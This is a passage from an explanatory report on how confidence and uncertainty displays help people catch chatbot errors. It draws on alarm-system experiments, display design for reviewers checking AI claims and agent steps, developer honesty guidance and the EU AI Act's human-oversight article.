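The first-person hedge made people reject an extra 3.0% of right answers and an extra 8.4% of wrong ones. If a share *x* of the hedged answers is right, the hedge improves accuracy when 8.4(1 − *x*) > 3.0*x*, or when *x* is below about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because they rest on small differences in one experiment with eight questions.

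Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. A first-person hedge on every answer would lead people to reject 27 more right answers and about 8 more wrong ones. Hedging only 150 answers, half of them wrong, would lead people to reject about 2 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, a small net benefit.

The balance also depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. If it is three times as bad, the first-person hedge is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 89% of the hedged answers are right. A chatbot that hedges too often may also lose users, since people who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers were less willing to use the system again.

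## How many levels of confidence people use

The displays described so far range from two levels to about a hundred, but few experiments on AI advice have varied only the number of levels. Psychologists who study alarms have run such experiments. Their participants monitor a simulated factory or aircraft and decide whether to act on a warning light, which is similar to deciding whether to act on a warning about an AI's answer.

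### Alarms with more than two levels

The simplest alarm has two levels, such as a green light for normal and a red light for a fault. Engineers usually make alarms very sensitive to avoid missing real faults, but this produces many false alerts. People who keep seeing false alerts respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A likelihood alarm adds one or more levels between normal and fault, such as a yellow light for a possible fault.

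In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) randomly assigned 44 students to an alarm with two, three or four levels. Each student inspected 100 containers of a chemical while doing subtractions elsewhere on the screen. The alarm classified each container, and the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, with no other information about it. A correct subtraction earned 1.5 points, while an unnecessary repair or a missed fault lost 2 points. The students had already practised with feedback, and the researchers had told them how often each kind of alert was right.

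All three alarms gave 68 alerts and differed only in how they coloured them.

| Alarm | Alert | Number of alerts | Real faults | Alerts people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With two levels, people ignored 30 of the 68 alerts. With three or four, they acted on every red alert and ignored most of the yellow ones. People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

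The averages suggest that missed faults may have fallen too. People had only the light to guide them, so they could pick out the real faults among alerts of the same colour only by chance. On that assumption, missed faults fell from about 13 with two levels to 12 with three and 9 with four, while unnecessary repairs fell from about 22 to 11 and then 9. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a drop from 13 missed faults to 9.

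### Merging four levels into two

People with the four-level alarm acted on 28 of the 34 red and amber alerts but on only one of the 34 yellow ones. They may have treated amber like red and yellow like green. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that, if so, the benefit came from a stricter cut-off rather than the extra level. A two-level alarm that turned red only when the four-level alarm would show red or amber might work just as well.

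The payoffs support this explanation. Both kinds of error had the same penalty, so the best policy was to act on an alert only if it was more likely than not to be real. Someone who acted only on red alerts would make 17 wrong decisions about the 68 alerts, whether the alarm had three levels or four. Also acting on amber alerts would not change the total, because half of them were real. The fourth level therefore would not have helped an ideal user. But people with three levels acted on 12 yellow alerts, most of them probably false, while people with four levels acted on only one. The fourth level seems to have helped by making the weakest warnings easier to ignore.

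In 2019, the same three researchers tested a strict two-level alarm in a new experiment with 60 students. About 69% of its red alerts were real, compared with 43% for the usual sensitive alarm. The strict alarm stayed green for more of the real faults, yet people using it missed significantly fewer faults than people using the sensitive alarm or alarms with three or four levels. They acted on nearly all of its red alerts, whereas most people with the sensitive alarm acted on only some.

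Many people in the study also merged levels, though not everyone did. Of the 14 people with four levels, ten ignored at least 90% of the yellow alerts, and seven acted on at least 90% of the amber ones. The four-level group distinguished faulty containers from good ones better than the group with the sensitive two-level alarm, but not significantly better than the three-level group.

More than four levels may add nothing. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels in an experiment with 48 people. Participants made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. Balaud and Manzey concluded that four levels was best.

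A serious drawback of a strict alarm is that it gives no warning of the faults it misses. The paper on the 2019 experiment questions whether many developers would accept this, since they could be held responsible for those faults, and suggests four levels as a compromise. But such a compromise works only if people pay attention to the weakest warnings. In the 2014 experiment, people ignored nearly all of the 34 yellow alerts, about six of which were real faults. Ignoring them would matter much more if missing a fault were far worse than making an unnecessary repair.

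### When people can check an alert

People in these experiments couldn't check whether an alert was real, but chatbot users can often check an answer. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 people, on the difference that being able to check makes. All the alarms had two levels, and between 10% and 90% of alerts were real, depending on the group.

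| Experiment | People | Could they check alerts? | Competing tasks | Usual response when 10% of alerts were real | Usual response when 70% were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | One | Ignored them | Acted on them |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Checked them | Checked them |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Checked them | Checked them |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Two | Ignored them | Acted on them |

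When people could not check, the cry-wolf effect was strong. Of the 35 people whose alerts were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alerts. This was reasonable because the two kinds of error had the same penalty and ignoring alerts left more time for the other task.

In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) had already analysed data from what appear to be the same 56 people. The participants' responses to alerts followed their own estimates of how often the alerts were right, and trust did not explain this relationship. Trust was lowest when half of the alerts were real, but people ignored more alerts when only 10% were real. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would therefore have misjudged where the cry-wolf effect was worst.

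People almost stopped ignoring alerts when they could check them. Even when 90% of alerts were false, nobody in the second experiment ignored more than 90% of their alerts. People with the least reliable alerts, of which only 10% were real, made the most correct decisions, getting 98% right. That fell to 82% when 70% of alerts were real, because people with more reliable alerts often acted without checking.

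All this checking reduced the number of subtractions people completed. In the groups whose alerts were real half the time or less, people who could check completed about 14 fewer than people who could not, a loss of about 21 points. When only 10% of alerts were real, the alarm correctly flagged about four faults per 100 containers. Checking every alert instead of ignoring it would have gained about 16 points, so people in that group may have lost more from checking than they gained. People also seemed to worry more about missing a fault than about making an unnecessary repair, although both carried the same penalty. When 90% of alerts were real, they usually acted on them without checking, although this carried the same 10% risk of a mistake as ignoring an alert when only 10% were real.

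Increasing the time per check from 8 to 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding another task had a larger effect, although both changes reduce the time left for other work. With the extra task, people started ignoring most alerts again when 10% were real, and acted on most of them without checking when 70% were real. They still checked most often when 30% or 50% were real.

### How an extra level changes what people check

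Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) combined the two questions in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. They gave 60 people an alarm with either two or three levels and let half of them check alerts by counting marks in a picture. Both alarms again gave 68 alerts. On the three-level alarm, 16 of these were red and 52 were amber.

People made fewer wrong decisions with a three-level alarm than with a two-level one when they couldn't check the alerts. If they could check, they made equally few errors with both alarms, but the extra level changed which alerts they checked.

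| Alert | Checked | Acted on without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, red | 92% | 1% |
| Three levels, amber | 92% | 1% |
| Three levels, red | 37% | 63% |

These rates imply that people with two levels checked about 63 of the 68 alerts, while people with three levels checked about 54. Nearly all of the difference came from red alerts, which were usually real. People with three levels also completed more subtractions. So the extra level reduced checking where it was least useful, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

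People's trust in the three-level alarm fell during the experiment, while trust in the two-level alarm rose slightly. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people judged the three-level alarm mainly by the amber alerts they checked, most of which were false. Similarly, a chatbot user who looks up only the claims marked as doubtful will find that many of them are right, and will seldom see how often the unmarked claims are right. The user could then think the signal is worse than it is.

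The benefit of extra levels may disappear when checking is harder. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made the raw data harder to consult and found no benefit of likelihood alarms over two-level ones. Alarms prone to false alerts can also lead people to re-check more often, even when the alarm has not gone off. Wiczorek and Meyer found this effect among people in a high-risk condition in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*.

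A study of cockpit alerts also found no general benefit from a third level. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. The alerts had either two levels or three, with the middle level for possible conflicts. In one experiment, the third level increased steering errors by about 7%. In the other, it made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when steering was difficult.

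The middle level may have been unhelpful because it covered only the hardest cases. It marked aircraft that would pass three miles apart, which counted as a conflict, or four miles apart, which did not. About half of these alerts were real conflicts, and the pilots had to work out which. Wiczorek and Manzey also question whether this was a likelihood alarm, because its levels depended on the distance between aircraft.

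### Categories and percentages in AI advice

Research on AI advice gives less direct evidence about the number of levels. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to forecast college admissions with help from a machine learning model. People were more likely to rely on the model when appropriate if its uncertainty was shown as ordered categories. But the study compared two visualisations of uncertainty, so the way the uncertainty was drawn may have mattered as well as the number of levels.

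*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared three ways of presenting a model's confidence: its raw score, a calibrated score, and the calibrated score expressed as a frequency. People who saw frequencies matched their reliance more closely to the model's confidence. But none of the formats reduced how often people switched to a wrong recommendation. Making a score easier to understand may therefore help people respond to it without helping them catch the model's mistakes.

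More detail doesn't consistently affect trust either. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested the predictions that more detailed estimates in decision aids would raise gig drivers' trust and reliance, and that ranges would lower them. The results only partly supported these predictions. Warren and colleagues' experiment can't show the effect of extra confidence levels because it used only two percentage values.

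*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends categories when a product has to display confidence, and numbers where people expect statistics. It also recommends turning confidence into suggestions for action where possible. The alarm experiments give some support to the advice about actions, because people often reduced the levels they saw to a choice between acting and not acting. The general preference for categories has less support.

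Researchers could separate the effect of format from the effect of the number of levels by adapting *Displaying uncertainty*, an older set of experiments on buying simulated stocks. The experiments varied the format (icons, phrases, numbers or combinations) separately from the number and size of the steps. A chatbot version could show the same confidence scores in two, four or a hundred levels and record which claims people look up.

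### From alarms to written answers

The number of levels people can use depends partly on how many actions they can choose from. In the factory experiments without checking, people could only repair a container or leave it, so one cut-off was enough. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can accept a claim, check it or discard it, which requires two cut-offs and therefore three levels.

However, the right cut-offs vary with the stakes. A chatbot might label every claim with an error risk below 20% as "high confidence". Someone choosing a film might check only claims with a risk above 40%, so the label is good enough. But someone looking up a medicine dose might want to check anything above 1%, and the label doesn't separate a risk of 0.5% from one of 15%. A percentage would let both people apply their own cut-offs. Designers could instead use different categories for medical questions, but they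 would need to know what the user plans to do with the answer.

Percentages are useful only if the differences between them mean something. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, rewording the request for confidence changed a model's confidence scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The difference between a displayed 81% and 84% would then depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the answer. Showing ten levels instead might lose little information, even for a user who would pay attention to every point.

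The cry-wolf effect will probably matter more as models improve. In the earlier example with the best probe, 10% of the names and dates were wrong, and about 44% of the flags were on real errors. If a better model got only 2% wrong and the probe worked as well as before, only about 13% of the flags would be on real errors. Manzey and colleagues changed the share of real alerts in this way, by making faults rarer while keeping the alarm's accuracy the same. Their results suggest that people with time might keep checking the flags, while busy people would start to ignore them. A stricter cut-off would make each flag more believable but leave more errors unmarked.

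The alarm results are weaker evidence for a particular number of levels, such as four. Participants had only a coloured light to judge by, whereas a chatbot user can read the answer and may know something about the subject. Participants also practised on many containers with feedback, and in most of these experiments they learned the alarm's exact error rates before the main task. Chatbot users seldom find out how often "high confidence" answers are right, so they may use extra levels less well than the participants did. Checking a container in the laboratory also always gave the right answer, while a web search may not settle whether a medical claim is true.

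## How to choose a display for human oversight

Researchers who study uncertainty signals give designers conflicting advice. Villavicencio and colleagues recommend choosing the unit size to suit the behaviour a designer wants. Do and colleagues recommend colouring every phrase. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decisions users make. Each recommendation has good reasons behind it but goes further than its evidence.

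### Choosing the unit by its effect on behaviour

Villavicencio and colleagues think that word-level shading reassures people and makes them more accepting of the AI, that people use step-level scores in place of outside checking, and that a whole-answer score makes people less sure of themselves. Designers should pick the display that produces the change they want, such as making overconfident users more cautious, increasing acceptance of the AI or encouraging independent fact-checking.

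None of the three displays significantly increased link clicks or searches, so the experiment doesn't show designers how to encourage fact-checking. Both whole-answer and step-level signals make users more cautious, since self-confidence fell with both, and fell more with the step-level display. Shading led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, and increasing acceptance is worthwhile only if people don't also accept more wrong answers. The displays also differed in visual design and scoring method, so a designer who copies only the unit size may not get the same effect.

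For difficult subjects, the researchers advise pairing a signal with explanations that help users understand what they look up. They did not test this advice, and explanations could make people check less. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who saw explanations were less likely to open all the evidence.

### Colouring every phrase

Do and colleagues recommend colouring every phrase when user preference is the main goal, and their preference rankings support that. They also suggest adjusting the unit to the length of the answer and letting users hide terms with high scores. They based the advice about length on three answers about different subjects, and each participant saw only one. They did not compare short and long versions of the same answer. They also did not test hiding terms, which might encourage people to treat whatever is left unmarked as safe.

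Another suggestion is to show ranges or broad colour bands instead of exact figures, because the scores can be wrong. Participants rated answers as easier to check with colours than with numbers. But the scores in the experiments were unusually accurate, so these ratings don't show how people would cope with unreliable scores.

The researchers also recommend these displays as a way to increase trust, which is the wrong goal for oversight because reviewers should trust a model's work only as far as its accuracy justifies. The scores measure agreement with a source, so a high score can mislead people if the source is unreliable.

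### Starting from users' decisions

Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 methods for estimating an LLM's uncertainty, all of which their developers had presented as helpful to users. They found that developers mostly test these methods on questions unlike those people ask chatbots. Of the 22 test sets that at least two papers used, 17 covered factual questions or common sense, and 15 were multiple choice. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, only 6.3% of queries were factual questions.

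The reviewers also asked whether each set reflected a real use of LLMs, had realistic inputs and was hard enough that people would want help. Only two sets, both built from real Google searches, met all three conditions. None of the sets involved decisions with serious consequences. Nineteen of the methods learn from example data, and developers had tested only ten of these on data unlike the examples.

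Devic and colleagues therefore call for experiments that compare three groups: people who get AI advice with an uncertainty signal, people who get the advice without the signal, and people who get no advice. They also want to know whether better calibration scores lead users to make better decisions. They cite BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, which researchers found sometimes matched human judgements poorly.

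The review shows that researchers have rarely tested these methods on realistic tasks or with users, which doesn't mean the methods fail to help. Most of the evidence that calibration is not enough comes from older systems that output a prediction instead of text. The paper also cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez as proving that calibrated models are always suboptimal when people combine the models' predictions with their own, but the proof covers only some situations.

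Starting from the user's decision is still the most useful of the three recommendations, because it doesn't assume that one unit size or style is best.

### From the costly error to the display

A designer should first identify the error that would do the most harm. In the Velotrane answer, that is accepting the wrong dose. In a contract summary, it might be a missing clause, and a checklist of expected clauses would catch that better than shading. Where wrong rejections are harmful, as when someone screens grant applications with an AI's help, the designer may care more about right answers that people reject.

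The next step is to identify the smallest unit that a person can check by itself. Mei and colleagues suggest that this depends on the task: a name in a biography, a causal link in an explanation, or a parameter or block of code in a program. A simple test is to show someone the marked text alone and ask whether they could look it up. They couldn't look up "40 mg", because it doesn't identify the medicine or what the figure refers to, but they could look up "The usual adult dose of Velotrane is 40 mg a day".

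The designer then has to measure how accurate the signal is at that unit, using the kind of output that users will see. AUROC is only a rough guide, because it gives as much weight to the order of claims at the bottom of the ranking as at the top. If users have time for five checks, the number of errors among the five highest-risk items in each answer is more useful. Results from other settings may not carry over. Devic and colleagues describe hospital software for detecting sepsis that performed poorly in use, partly because conditions differed from those in which it was developed. Clinicians came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

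If the signal is accurate enough, the display should fit the decision. The pairings below follow from the evidence in earlier sections, but no experiment has compared them all.

| The user has to decide | Suitable display |
|---|---|
| Whether to use an answer or ask for a new one | Whole-answer score |
| Which claims to look up in limited time | Ranked list of claims |
| What to correct in a text they will read in full | Marks on phrases |
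| Whether an argument holds together | Scores for steps, with sources for the facts |

If the signal is barely better than chance at the chosen unit, a designer should use a larger unit or show no signal. Finally, the designer should test whether people catch the error named at the start.

### Forty claims and five checks

Suppose a model writes a report with 40 claims, and a reviewer has time to check five. A check always shows whether a claim is right. A detector assigns a 40% risk of error to each of five claims and about 6% to each of the other 35. If these risks are accurate, the report contains four errors on average, two in each group.

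A whole-answer score could be 1%, the chance that all 40 claims are right if their errors are independent, or 90%, the expected share that are right. Either score would help a manager decide which of several reports to review, but neither would help the reviewer decide which claims to check in this one. A reviewer who checked five claims at random would find 0.5 errors on average.

Word-level shading can do little better. If each claim has 15 words and the display shades the least probable tenth of all words, it shades 60 words. If those words are scattered at random, about 32 of the 40 claims will contain at least one. Even if all four errors are among those 32 claims, checking five of them at random would find only about 0.6 errors on average. Darker shading often marks an unusual choice of words rather than a factual error, so it doesn't reliably help the reviewer choose which claims to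 check.

| Display | How the reviewer chooses | Average errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer score | Five claims at random | 0.5 |
| Word-level shading | Five claims that contain a shaded word | 0.6 |
| Ranked list | The five claims with the highest risk | 2.0 |
| Ranked list with sampling | Four high-risk claims and one other at random | 1.7 |

The reviewer finds the most errors with the ranked list because it uses accurate scores for whole claims. Colouring the five riskiest claims in the text would direct the reviewer to the same places, so this example doesn't show that lists are better than colours. With a list, though, the reviewer doesn't have to search the report and compare shades by eye.

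The list should also account for harm. Suppose one of the claims with a 6% risk of error is a medicine dose, where an error would be ten times as bad as elsewhere. Its expected harm is then about 0.6 units, compared with 0.4 for a claim with a 40% risk, so the dose should come first. Mei and colleagues did not include harm in the U-Lens ranking.

Even with the ranked list, two errors remain on average, and the real number would be higher because reviewers misjudge some of the claims they check. If a single missed error could injure someone, five checks are too few with any display, and the reviewer needs more time or a shorter report.

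### Why the reviewer should sample unflagged claims

In this example, half of the errors are among the 35 claims that the list leaves out. A reviewer who checks only listed claims learns how often the detector raises false alarms but not how many errors it misses. If the reviewer replaced one of the five checks with a random check of an unlisted claim, they would find about one fewer error every three reports, but they would learn whether the unlisted claims are as safe as the detector implies.

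The random checks become informative when someone collects the results. Over 20 reports, they cover 20 unlisted claims. If the error rate among unlisted claims is about 6%, the chance of finding four or more errors is below 3%. If the rate has risen to 20%, perhaps because the company has started using the model on a new subject, that chance is 59%. Four errors would therefore be a good reason to test the detector again. A team that finds no errors in 60 random checks can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

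Software should draw the random sample of claims, because reviewers who choose for themselves may pick claims that already look doubtful. The display could show a notice that the list includes a randomly chosen claim, without marking which one it is, so that reviewers check every item with equal care.

Mei and colleagues suggest two other protections against neglect of unmarked text, though they tested neither. A display should state what the system has and has not checked, and users should be able to switch between the list and a full reading. In their study, participants took the recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks with U-Lens, so a display should leave the method of checking to the user. Eight of the 18 participants said the explanations contained too much information or were repetitive, so the reason for each flag should be short.

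### Testing whether people catch errors

To test a display properly, researchers need reports in which experts have already checked every claim. They can then count the errors that reviewers correct or miss and the correct claims they reject, and measure how long the review takes. Every display should use the same uncertainty scores, and one group should see no uncertainty signal. Ratings of trust and ease of use are not an adequate test, because both can rise without anyone finding an error.

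It also helps to count both how many wrong claims reviewers checked and how many they recognised as wrong. If reviewers check the wrong claims but still accept them, as seems to have happened with the whole-answer signal in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, better marks won't help. The reviewers may need better sources, more time or more knowledge of the subject.

Small tests can detect only large differences. Suppose reviewers make five checks per report and catch an average of 2 errors with one display and 1.6 with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 110 reviewed reports per display, and more if each reviewer's results tend to be similar across reports. The U-Lens study had at most 18 reviewed reports per display.

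### Confidence in the steps of an agent's work

An AI agent may search for files, write code and send messages before a person sees the result. Scores for each step could show the person where to look, but small risks add up. If an agent takes 20 steps and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 67%. A display that flags only steps below 90% would flag none of them, although about one such run in three would contain an error. Reviewers therefore need a score for the whole run as well as scores for the steps.

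A display should prompt the reviewer to check an agent's work before any step that the agent can't reverse, even if the risk of error is low. A reviewer can correct a paragraph in a report at any time before sending it, but can't always reverse a payment or recover a deleted file.

No published experiment seems to have shown people confidence scores for an agent's individual steps and recorded which steps they checked. The nearest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Gaole He and others that showed people each step of an LLM's decision process. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, this helped people think more critically but also overloaded them and did not improve their results. Adding a score to every step could help people decide which steps to read, or it could add to the overload.

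### What developers ask of their models

Developers' public guidance covers what a model should write when it is unsure, but leaves most display decisions open. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the new version's five values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

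That principle does not specify whether a model should express doubt about a whole answer or a single claim, or whether it should use numbers or words. OpenAI also removed much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. An earlier version had a separate instruction to "express uncertainty". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists it as a guideline, a default that context can override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

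Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and act. Its standards of honesty include being calibrated and open about confidence. It too treats this as a matter of character, and it does not prescribe a unit size or whether to express confidence in numbers or words.

This kind of guidance can influence how a model hedges in its text, but it can't produce a reliable heat map or ranked list. Those require tested scores and an interface to show them, so the companies that build products on these models still have to choose the display.

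### What the EU AI Act requires

The law says more about what human overseers must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. It does not apply to every chatbot. Providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

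- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

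Article 14 does not mention confidence scores or how much of an answer each score should cover, so a provider could meet it with or without an uncertainty signal. A provider that shows a percentage has good reason to state what the number refers to, because people read the same figure in several ways and the article requires support for correct interpretation.

Awareness of over-reliance is also not enough to prevent it. Many participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues knew that chatbots make mistakes but still accepted wrong answers. To show that its human oversight is effective, a provider would therefore need to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.
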